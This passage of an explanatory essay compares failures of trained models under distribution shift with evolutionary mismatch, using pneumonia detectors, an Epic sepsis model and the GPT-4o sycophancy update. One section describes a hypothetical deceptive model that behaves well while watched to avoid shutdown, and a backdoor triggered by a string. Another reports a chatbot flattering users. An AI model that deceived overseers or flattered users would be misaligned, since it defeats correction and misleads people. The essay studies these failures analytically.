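Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate V_ε for real networks. He also asks whether a network's prior resembles one over computer programs, where simple programs automatically get more weight, and doubts that this is true of every architecture. Without these answers, an engineer can't use the bound to tell whether her network will favour the coin or the wall. Another gap is that engineers train networks by gradient descent, which at best approximates Bayesian learning.

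### Models that can tell training from use

Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying pair of models. One does what its developers intended. The other has a different goal but knows that the developers may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well for as long as it thinks they would notice. Training could not distinguish the two, even if the developers scored every action correctly, because both models behave identically in training.

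The second, deceptive model needs some way to recognise when it can safely misbehave, and the sign could be as small as a few extra characters in a request. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, whose requests contained a special string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the string was present. But the researchers had put both the string and the bad behaviour into the training data. The deceptive model, which Shah and colleagues present as a hypothetical case, would have to find its own sign and would show no bad behaviour in training.

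The view that the training distribution is a precise reference can partly account for a model that behaves well in training but misbehaves in deployment. If a fixed model misbehaves on 0% of inputs in training and 30% in deployment, at least 30% of deployment inputs must be of a kind that has zero probability in training. But the difference might be a date in a long document or a sign that the user is a real customer. An engineer who did not know which feature the model was using could compare thousands of others and find no change between training and deployment.

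Learning without the i.i.d. assumption does not remove this problem. In Bushnaq's setting, weights that predict correctly until a mistake would do lasting harm are not penalized in training, so Bayesian updating does not rule them out. The bound might allow only a few such mistakes, but one could be enough to do lasting harm.

Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal computation as well as its outputs. If the deceptive model represents that its developers would object to its plans, that representation might be visible during training, before any bad behaviour occurs. They caution that selecting models this way could produce one that also deceives the inspection method.

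## How many deployment failures come from a mismatch

If a model behaved well throughout training and misbehaved only in use, all its failures would come from a mismatch. Most systems also make errors under training conditions, so a mismatch can explain only part of their failures. For a fixed model, the share of deployment errors that it could explain is

(R_deployment − R_training) / R_deployment.

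For the camera-trap classifier, this share is (41.04 − 19.06) / 41.04, or about 54%. The formula gives only an upper limit, because two measured error rates can also differ by chance or because people defined or scored the errors differently. Plaut considers a mismatch the likely cause of deployment failures but does not estimate its share.

### Other causes of failure

Plaut concedes that a system may have made the same error in training. Its developers may have missed the error because it was rare or they tested too little, or they may have found it and accepted it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such case (0.99999^10,000). If the chatbot has a million conversations a day after deployment, it will give dangerous advice about ten times a day, even if these conversations come from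 the same distribution as the test. Its developers would probably think this was a new problem, although the failure rate has not changed.

Plaut also leaves out harm that arises when several agents interact, even though each behaves safely on its own. He notes that adding agents is literally a distribution shift, but the result does not fit the usual meaning of misgeneralization. The queue for remote help during San Francisco's power cut was a multi-agent failure of this kind. Plaut also considers privacy problems largely unrelated to distribution shift.

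A model can also fail because training rewarded the unwanted behaviour, or because its developers chose the wrong label, so an answer that matches the training data is wrong for the user. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist of 32 questions for research that uses machine learning, covers the definition of the outcome, data leakage and statistical uncertainty separately from whether results generalise. *Data leakage* occurs when a test gives the model information it would not have in real use. This inflates the test score, so a lower score in deployment may be the accurate one.

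### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

One of Plaut's examples is good evidence for his view. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

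A network trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. A network trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new images from there and 0.717 on NIH images. Neither scored significantly lower on images from Indiana, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the study could have missed a substantial drop.

A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined and 0.815 in Indiana. The combined score is misleading, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH images. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any lungs, would have scored 0.861. Within each hospital, the joint network did about as well as a network trained there alone. Another network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals,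 partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient.

To test whether pneumonia detectors used this shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
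|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. The gap grew as the hospital became more predictive, which is strong evidence that the networks relied on a clue that Indiana's images lacked.

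However, the shortcut widened the gap mainly by raising the score at the training hospitals, so most of the gap does not represent extra harm to patients in Indiana. The gap grows by 0.251 between the balanced data and the top row. A better score at the training hospitals accounts for 0.160 of this, and a worse score in Indiana accounts for only 0.091, which is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases.

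Part of each drop between Mount Sinai and the NIH may instead reflect different standards for labeling pneumonia. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used.

### The Epic sepsis model

Zech and colleagues also warn of shortcuts that exist in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A similar problem may have affected a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

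Epic Systems, which sells health records software, built its sepsis prediction model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

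Cai and colleagues cite this result as an example of poor performance under distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gives a different explanation in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts issued after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides define sepsis differently. The patients, the definition and the timing all changed together, so nobody can tell from these results alone how much each contributed to the drop of 0.13 to 0.20.

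Later studies changed fewer things at once. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored Epic's original model in two ways on the same hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. A move to a new hospital cannot explain this fall. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reveal that a clinician already thinks the patient has sepsis. Epic replied, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients.

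Performance also varies between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one clinical definition at four US health systems and found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. These differences don't necessarily reflect distance from the training data. A newer version of the model also varied between sites, and the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay and in patients with more complex illnesses. Such patients could be harder for any model, wherever its training data came from.

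The newer version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at the same four systems. Epic had switched to a different type of model, addressed earlier criticisms of its methods, and tuned the model on each site's own records. The study did not test an untuned copy, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from bringing the training data closer to deployment.

The scoring method alone can change the AUC by more than the drop that started the dispute. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the newer version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately, a difference of 0.24 with the same model and patients.

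The label may also be wrong for its purpose. Many developers label their training data using Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition that dates onset from signs of infection and organ damage. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that raised its alert exactly at that onset would match its training label perfectly but still be seven hours late by these clinicians' judgment. It would be just as late on the training data, so the delay would not be a mismatch failure.

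### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy mainly to how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each response, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had limited sycophancy.

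A change in reward weights can teach a model to flatter users. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and quality the rest, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. Training would then favour flattery even on the training prompts, before any user had sent an unfamiliar request.

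On this account, the failure is one of Plaut's exceptions. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

A distribution shift may still have contributed to the failure. OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions change over time. If personal conversations were rare in training, the updated model may have behaved worse in them, or its flattery may have done more harm there.

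OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored the earlier version, which it describes as more balanced. Users' requests can hardly have changed much in that time, so a shift in requests alone does not explain the sudden sycophancy. Comparing the two versions in deployment does not show whether the update was already as sycophantic on its training prompts. OpenAI could check by running the update on a sample of those prompts, but it reports no such result in its account, which it calls an early assessment.

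### Testing the cause

The most direct test is to rerun the system under training conditions, because any claim of mismatch needs that error rate for comparison with the one in deployment. If the withdrawn update gave sycophantic answers to 20% of its training prompts and 20% of users' requests, the mismatch would explain none of the sycophantic answers users received. If the rates were 5% in training and 20% in deployment, it could explain up to three-quarters of them. The rerun has to include everything that affected the model's behaviour in training, which for an agent may include its tools and their faults.

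An engineer can reweight the old error rates without rerunning anything, as in the hospital forecasts, but can't use this method to test a cause that nobody recorded. An engineer can also retrain the model with the suspected condition added, as with the CoinRun agents that trained with a few moved coins. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they changed how pneumonia cases were divided between hospitals. Retraining needs a control. If a developer adds 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital and the model improves there, the reason could be where the X-rays came from or just the larger training set. To find out which, the developer could train a second copy with 1,000 extra X-rays from the original hospital instead.

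None of these tests can rule out chance unless someone also measures how much the results vary. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a set from the same institution that extended later into the pandemic. They also redrew the training set from the original data 200 times. If scores near 0.67 were common among those 200 runs, an unlucky division of the data could produce a drop of this size without any distribution shift.

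### Dividing a change among several shifts

When several conditions change at once, an engineer may want to know how much each one contributed to a failure. The three-part decomposition from Cai and colleagues only separates changes in inputs from changes in their relation to the outcome. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) provides a finer breakdown using the *Shapley value*, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players.

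The analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The graph splits the joint distribution into mechanisms, such as the distribution of patients' ages and the rate of frailty at each age. For every combination of mechanisms, the method reweights the training data to estimate how the model would perform if only those mechanisms had changed. It then introduces the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each change's effect across the orders.

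The model's error rate is 8% at the first of the two imaginary hospitals. It rises to 15.5% with the second hospital's mix of ages alone, to 10% with that hospital's higher rate of frailty among older patients alone, and to 22.5% with both.

| Change | Effect if introduced first (points) | Effect if introduced second (points) | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More older patients | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
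| More frailty among older patients | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the whole rise of 14.5 points. Frailty among older patients matters more when there are more of them, so its effect depends on the order in which the two changes are applied. Averaging over the orders is a reasonable convention for dividing the part of the rise that the two changes produce together.

The method assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. It also assumes that the mechanisms change independently and that the training data cover every value each mechanism produces in deployment. The analyst needs the graph because data alone generally cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which both shifts change a model's error by the same amount.

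The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on patients in the Midwestern United States and tested on patients in the South. They had deliberately reduced the number of older patients in the training data, so they knew one cause of the drop in performance. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When the researchers added older patients and retrained the model, the rise shrank by 36.6%. The two percentages are encouragingly close, and they need not match exactly because the attribution keeps the model fixed while retraining replaces it. The test favoured the method, however, since the researchers created the shift in age themselves and included age in the graph.

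The method is designed to attribute the entire change in performance to shifts. If one hospital identified sepsis from billing codes and another from clinical signs, the method would treat the difference in labels as a change in the relation between patients and disease. If a behaviour were equally common in training and deployment, as the sycophancy may have been, the method would have no change to divide among shifts. It can compare shifts, but an analyst needs other evidence to rule out the rival causes.

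The pneumonia, sepsis and GPT-4o cases are too few and too well known to show what share of all deployment failures come from a mismatch. To estimate that share from incident reports, a reviewer would need to know how often each failure, defined and scored the same way, occurred under training conditions. The reviewer would also have to decide whether to count incidents or people harmed. Suppose nine incidents caused by mismatches harm 100 people each, and a tenth, caused by a badly chosen reward, harms 9,100. Mismatches then account for 90% of the incidents but 9% of the people harmed.

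## Criticism of the ancestral environment in evolutionary psychology and medicine

Researchers in evolutionary medicine blame diseases such as diabetes on a mismatch between modern conditions and the *environment of evolutionary adaptedness* (EEA), the past conditions to which a trait is supposed to be adapted. They can't test patients in the EEA the way an engineer who suspects a mismatch can rerun a model on its training prompts. Critics have argued for decades about whether anyone can say what those past conditions were.

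### From Bowlby to Tooby and Cosmides

The idea that modern environments don't match ancestral ones predates the terms "EEA" and "mismatch". A 1922 book explained poor mental health with a theory of the "Cave Man in the Modern City", and in the 1950s the geneticist Neel argued that modern diets high in fat and salt put new selection pressures on human metabolism. Bourrat and Griffiths credit the psychologist John Bowlby with introducing the term EEA in a 1969 book on attachment. Bowlby was fairly sure that no environment in which civilised people live matches the one in which their stable behavioural systems evolved. The word "mismatch" appeared in 1988 in a paper by Eaton and colleagues on chronic disease among "Stone Agers in the fast lane".

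In 1990, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides gave Bowlby's term, which suggests a place where people once lived, a more abstract meaning. Elton's *Environments, Adaptation and Evolutionary Medicine* reports that they held that each adaptation has its own EEA, a "statistical composite of environments". The EEA of a fear of snakes, for example, would be an environment nobody ever lived in, because it would summarise the conditions that affected how many offspring fearful and fearless ancestors had over all the generations in which the fear evolved.

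### Objections to the EEA

Elton complains that practice has not kept up with the definition. Tooby and Cosmides, like many others, still rely largely on the Pleistocene, an epoch that lasted well over a million years, ended about 11,000 years ago, and was far from uniform. Between about 2 million and 1.4 million years ago, the land around Koobi Fora in East Africa changed from woodland to more open country and then to grassland with few trees. Later, some warm spells began within a few decades, or one or two human generations. By 1.8 million years ago, early humans were also living as far away as Georgia. The phrase "the Pleistocene savanna" therefore doesn't specify which part of the epoch or which place it refers to.

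The anthropologist Robert Foley argued that the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) is useful only if researchers specify it trait by trait, because different traits evolved at different times. He linked humans' intense sociality to the origin of the catarrhine primates, the group that includes Old World monkeys, apes and humans, long before the Pleistocene. Our inability to make vitamin C is older still. It goes back to ancestors whose lineage split from that of the lemurs about 50 million years ago and who presumably got enough of the vitamin from fruit. In Europe, adults' ability to digest milk spread within the last 10,000 years.

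In 1998, William Irons proposed another name, the "adaptively relevant environment", for the features of the past that a particular adaptation needed to work. Bourrat and Griffiths report that the philosopher David Buller objects to evolutionary psychologists treating the EEA as one specific set of factors, because a species can live in many environments while a trait evolves.

Little evidence of the EEA survives, so researchers often fill the gaps by observing people who hunt and gather today, especially in the Kalahari and the Australian deserts. Elton replies that these ways of life have developed alongside farming and are not relics, and that some are recent responses to outside pressure. The Hill Kharia of northern Bengal, for example, have moved back and forth between farming and foraging, partly because of pressure from other groups. She sees no compelling reason to treat foragers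 as better examples of the EEA than traditional farmers or herders.

Even with good evidence, people can disagree about what counts as new. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, discusses a dispute over whether vegetarianism is new to our species. The fact that our ancestors ate meat suggests that it is, but it could also be seen as one more food taboo, and every human society has those. The two camera-trap teams had the same problem, since they agreed about the pictures but not about which population they came from.

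Cofnas's solution is to call an environment novel if it stops a trait from doing what natural selection favoured it for. A mouse in a house without cats cannot use its ability to escape from them, so the house counts as a mismatch even though it is good for the mouse. Bourrat and Griffiths reject this definition because evolutionary medicine uses mismatch to explain harm. Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, adds the reverse case. A taste for sweet food may still make people seek out sugar, as selection favoured, and harm them because sugar is now everywhere.

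The last objection concerns *niche construction*, the process by which organisms alter their own surroundings. Farmers who kept cattle, for instance, created the conditions in which digesting milk became an advantage. A population that keeps changing its environment is not adapting to a fixed target. Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown raised this objection to the EEA. They still accepted mismatch, which they considered a truism, but argued that humans reduce it by changing their surroundings to suit themselves.

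### The EEA as a weighted sum

Bourrat and Griffiths argue that scientists who model natural selection normally treat the EEA as a set of parameters rather than a fixed list of conditions. The parameters' values represent a weighted sum of the environments a population experienced during the period that matters for the trait. To study adaptations to high altitude, for example, researchers try to establish how long the ancestors of today's highlanders lived at which altitudes. Bourrat and Griffiths concede that some researchers, including Eaton and colleagues in 1988, have treated the EEA as a fixed list.

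In a simple version, a trait's expected fitness in the EEA is

W_EEA = Σ wₑ Wₑ,

where wₑ is the share of the relevant past spent in environment e and Wₑ is the average reproductive success of individuals with the trait there, compared with individuals without it. Suppose a trait gives a value of 1.3 in the mountains and 0.9 in the valleys. If a population spent 30% of its past in the mountains, the sum is 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.02, and selection slightly favours the trait. If new archaeological finds reduce the mountain share to 20%, the sum is 0.98, and selection works against it.

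This reply deals well with the objections from Foley and Buller, because a sum can include many places and periods and can differ between traits. It helps less with missing evidence, because a revision of ten percentage points was enough to reverse the result. Bourrat and Griffiths are most comfortable with cases where a condition stayed roughly constant through human evolution and then underwent a documented change. Their example is parasitic gut worms, which are now almost absent from rich countries.

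Niche construction makes the sum harder to calculate. In 1983, the biologist Richard Lewontin described the process with one equation for how the population changes and another for how its environment changes, each depending on both:

change in population = f(population, environment)
change in environment = g(population, environment).

The model then produces the weights and the order of the environments instead of taking them as inputs. Bourrat and Griffiths argue that this approach is more complicated but not necessarily intractable.

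### Errors in a normal environment

Organisms also make mistakes in the conditions to which they are adapted. Some water fleas grow defensive armour when they detect chemicals that predators release. Growing armour takes resources that a flea could use to reproduce, so it is a waste in a pool without predators. Because the chemical signal is imperfect, some fleas will grow armour they don't need and others will lack armour they need, however well selection has tuned their response to the signal.

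Suppose half of all pools contain predators. The chemical is present in 90% of these pools and, by accident, in 10% of the safe ones. With predators around, a flea has 6 offspring if it has armour and 1 if it does not. In a safe pool, it has 7 with armour and 10 without. Fleas that follow the rule "grow armour if the chemical is present" then average

0.5 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 10) = 7.6 offspring.

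Fleas would average 6.5 if they always grew armour and 5.5 if they never did. The rule is better than either, but 10% of the fleas that follow it develop the wrong body for their pool.

Suppose a factory releases a similar chemical, so that 90% of safe pools contain it too. The rule then produces the wrong body in 50% of fleas, and their average falls to 6.4, slightly below what constant armour would achieve. About 10 of every 50 errors would have happened anyway. Similarly, of the camera-trap classifier's 41 errors per hundred new images, 19 are expected and 22 are extra.

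Bourrat and Griffiths built a taxonomy around this distinction and restated it in a shorter review, *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023).

| Kind of mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evolutionary | A fixed trait suits past conditions better than present ones | Genes that helped people survive on scarce food promote diabetes when food is plentiful |
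| Evolutionary developmental | A signal that guides development no longer means what it did | Infants form tastes from flavours in milk, and formula lacks the flavours of vegetables |
| Simple developmental | A signal that is usually reliable misleads one individual | A flea grows armour in a pool without predators |
| Evolutionary physiological | A signal that guides a short-term response no longer means what it did | A whole population has raised stress hormones because of something new and harmless |
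| Simple physiological | A usually reliable short-term response is wrong on one occasion | An animal has raised stress hormones in safe surroundings |

The "simple" developmental and physiological kinds of mismatch do not require any change in the environment. They lower *realised fitness*, the number of offspring an individual actually has, while the rule still maximises *expected fitness*, the average over the conditions the population meets. For these cases, Griffiths and Bourrat compare the flea's pool with another pool in which armour would have helped, rather than with the EEA.

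Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, describe insects that prefer to lay their eggs in ponds without fish but sometimes choose wrongly. They regard the larvae that end up in ponds with fish as mismatched, but leave open whether the species is, since the mix of ponds has stayed the same in every generation. By contrast, the definition of a mismatch failure used for trained models would exclude both these larvae and the fleas in unpolluted pools, because their error rate is the normal one.

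The same disease can belong to more than one category. According to the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis, a fetus that gets signs of poor nutrition develops a body suited to scarcity, and this body is prone to diabetes if food turns out to be plentiful. This is an evolutionary developmental mismatch if modern life systematically gives fetuses the wrong signs, but a simple developmental mismatch if the signs are as reliable as ever and some fetuses are unlucky. A researcher couldn't distinguish the two by counting patients with diabetes, and would need to know how often the signs were wrong in the past.

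### When food contains less protein

A case from nutrition shows how precise a mismatch hypothesis can be if it concerns a single variable. Many animals, including humans, tend to keep their protein intake close to a target, and eat more or less fat and carbohydrate as a result. Let P be the energy a person gets from protein and s the share of protein in the energy of her food. If she always eats until she reaches P, her intake of other energy is

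N = P(1 − s)/s.

Suppose her target is 280 kilocalories of protein a day. If protein supplies 14% of the energy in her food, she eats 280/0.14 = 2,000 kilocalories, including 1,720 from fat and carbohydrate. If protein's share falls to 12.5%, she has to eat 2,240 kilocalories to get the same protein, including 1,960 from fat and carbohydrate. The fall of 1.5 percentage points raises her intake of fat and carbohydrate by 14%, while a rise of 1.5 points from 14% would lower it by about 11%.

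Bourrat and Griffiths illustrate a simple evolutionary mismatch with a hypothesis about overeating. According to the hypothesis, food high in fat and carbohydrate but low in protein was rare in the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA). The body cannot easily store protein, so when such food was all there was, it was worth overeating to get enough protein. This food is now common, and the same tendency leads people to overeat every day.

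The hypothesis predicts how much people will overeat at any given share of protein in food today, using only one fact about the past, the usual share back then. The prediction depends on how strictly people keep to their protein target. If the person in the example settled for 265 kilocalories of protein, her non-protein intake would rise by 8% instead of 14%. Bourrat and Griffiths present the case as hypothetical and consider the causes of human obesity unresolved.

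### Tests that don't reconstruct the whole past

Insects that lay their eggs in water often lay them on solar panels instead. Lloyd and colleagues describe the explanation given by Horváth and his team, which is that the insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, and solar panels polarise light even more strongly than water. When the team added white, non-polarising borders to the panels, insects were 10 to 26 times less attracted to them. The team needed to know only how water reflects light, which has not changed, and could test the explanation by altering one feature of the new environment.

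Human diseases are harder. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set out three criteria:

1. The condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one.
2. It depends on some particular variable that differs between the two.
3. A known biological mechanism connects the change in that variable to the condition.

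To approximate the ancestral environment, some researchers study present-day groups who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, with little processed food or medical care. They accept that no living population represents its ancestors perfectly. But many of these groups are now moving to towns and buying processed food, so researchers can compare members of one population who live in different ways. This design partly avoids Elton's objection, because researchers can show that a new diet causes disease without assuming that anyone still lives as people did in the Pleistocene. However, calling the result an *evolutionary* mismatch still requires some claim about the past.

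Heart disease meets the first two criteria fairly well. It is rare in these groups, whose members get five to ten times as much physical activity each day as adults in industrialised societies. People in industrialised societies who are about that active also have low rates of heart disease. Diet, inequality and social life differ too, so activity is probably not the whole explanation.

The third criterion has proved much harder to meet for genes, and Lea and colleagues find only a handful of clear cases. In one, variants of the gene APOL1 protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. These variants are common in African populations and among African Americans, and they raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans. A less clear case is a variant of the gene CREBRF in Samoans, which shows signs of past selection and makes cells store more fat. It raises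 the risk of obesity 1.3-fold, as the theory of genes adapted to scarcity predicts, but lowers the risk of diabetes 1.6-fold, which the theory does not predict.

A disease can also harm health without lowering fitness. Morris (2019), in *Be fruitful and multiply*, points out that standard mismatch explanations of short sight and breast cancer don't address how many children people have. Glasses reduce any disadvantage of short sight, and breast cancer often comes after a woman's reproductive years. Natural selection acts on fitness, so a condition that harms only health may not be an evolutionary mismatch. He suggests that doctors use mismatch as a heuristic for finding treatments worth testing instead of as an explanation. Similarly, whether there was a mismatch at the two imaginary hospitals depended on the choice between error rate and weighted loss.

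### Traits that keep working in new conditions

Departure from the EEA does not cause failure in general, or humans would do badly almost everywhere. Egeland points out that humans evolved without shops but can buy nutritious food in supermarkets on a budget, and that scientists have measured the speed of light. He calls a trait *mismatch-resistant* if it is relatively unlikely to become harmful as conditions move away from those in which it evolved, and if it has been useful, or at least not harmful, over the weighted mix of environments that the population has encountered since then.

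Tooby and Cosmides held that adaptations exploit the enduring properties of past environments, which makes it puzzling that some traits cope with new conditions. Egeland answers that variation can itself be an enduring property. When conditions keep changing, selection may favour flexible traits over ones tuned to any single condition, a process the anthropologist Richard Potts calls *variability selection*. The immune system, for example, produces many different antibodies at random and multiplies those that work, so it can fight parasites that no ancestor met.

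Egeland also wants a stricter definition of mismatch. Suppose that, in an asexual species, individuals with some trait had three offspring on average in the EEA and have two today. The trait is mismatched in Bourrat and Griffiths's sense because these individuals have fewer offspring than before, even though they still more than replace themselves. Egeland would reserve a second, absolute sense of mismatch for traits whose average number of offspring has fallen from above one to below one.

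His hypothesis is plausible, but it predicts little so far. He does not claim that any specific trait is mismatch-resistant, and a researcher can identify one only by its record of coping with change. He acknowledges that such a trait could still fail in the future. Its record gives only inductive support for expecting it to cope.

### Which objections apply to trained models

Critics object that evidence about the past is lacking, and developers can do more to avoid this objection than any other. Biologists infer the weights in the EEA from fossils, lake sediments and patterns of settlement, whereas a developer chooses how often each source appears in training and can store every example. The objection still applies to outsiders who study a closed model, though the evidence they lack is secret rather than lost.

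Developers can also repeat training with one condition changed. For example, researchers moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels and learned how its placement affected what the agent pursued. The largest models cost too much to retrain for every hypothesis, and two runs on the same data can differ, but researchers can measure that variation by training several copies, as D'Amour and colleagues did. Biologists can run similar experiments with bacteria, but they can't rerun human evolution to change one condition or to measure how much the outcome varies.

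Foley's and Irons's objections apply almost unchanged to general-purpose models. A model may have learned Swahili grammar in pretraining and learned to refuse dangerous requests in post-training, so "the training distribution" is not a single reference for both, just as the Pleistocene is not a single reference for both human sociality and milk digestion. Under Irons's remedy, an engineer explaining a failed refusal would ask which training examples the model needed to learn to refuse, and how the failed case differs from them.

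It is also hard to decide what counts as new relative to the ancestral environment. A perfect record of the past would not settle the dispute over vegetarianism, just as a complete corpus did not settle whether the tenant's question about her lease was out-of-distribution.

Niche construction has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a model's own attempts become its training data. Lewontin's pair of equations also describes this process if the model takes the place of the population. A developer can log the attempts, which biologists cannot do for extinct populations. Laland and Brown suggest that humans reduce mismatch by changing their surroundings. One of the two imaginary medical chatbots did something similar when it asked users about their medication and got messages that it handled better.

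Machine learning researchers can separate errors that occur in a normal environment from failures caused by mismatch more easily than biologists can. A held-out test measures, within a known margin, how often a model errs under training conditions. To do the same, researchers on the thrifty phenotype would need a comparable error rate for ancient pregnancies.

Egeland's idea suggests that a model's performance in new conditions depends both on how varied its training data was and on how far those conditions are from the average of that data. For example, two training sets can have the same average brightness even if one contains only pictures taken at dusk and the other mixes noon with midnight. His caution also applies, since Waymo's checks at dark traffic lights had worked in several smaller power cuts before they caused a backlog in a larger one.

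### Evolution as an analogy for AI training

Writers on AI risk also argue about whether human evolution is evidence for how trained models will behave. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes. It gave people desires, such as those for sweet food and sex, that led to survival and children in past conditions, but it did not make them care about spreading their genes. Once people had more options, they invented contraception and sweeteners with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training likewise selects an AI for its results, so a capable AI will probably want something other than what its developers rewarded. The difference might not show until the AI has options it lacked in training.

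Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to earlier versions of this argument in essays published in 2023. Evolution shapes a person's behaviour only indirectly, by selecting genes that set up a brain, which then learns from its own experience. Unlike a model that is trained on one distribution and used on another, a modern city-dweller did all her learning in the modern world. In Pope's view, an ancient person and a modern one are like two separate training runs on different data, so the difference in their behaviour is little evidence of how a single trained model behaves after a shift.

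Pope also thinks developers have much finer control than evolution had. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights directly in response to its behaviour, whereas evolution could influence the brain only through the genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At two bits per base pair, the genome holds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection, so genes cannot specify in any detail what a person will learn.

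Biologists' taxonomy helps to sort out this disagreement. When an infant raised on formula learns to avoid vegetables, the mismatch is in the rule by which infants learn tastes. The closest AI counterpart is a reward function or training method that worked on old data but gives bad results on new data. Pope is right that this differs from releasing a finished model into new conditions, but the human case is still relevant because developers reuse training methods on new data.

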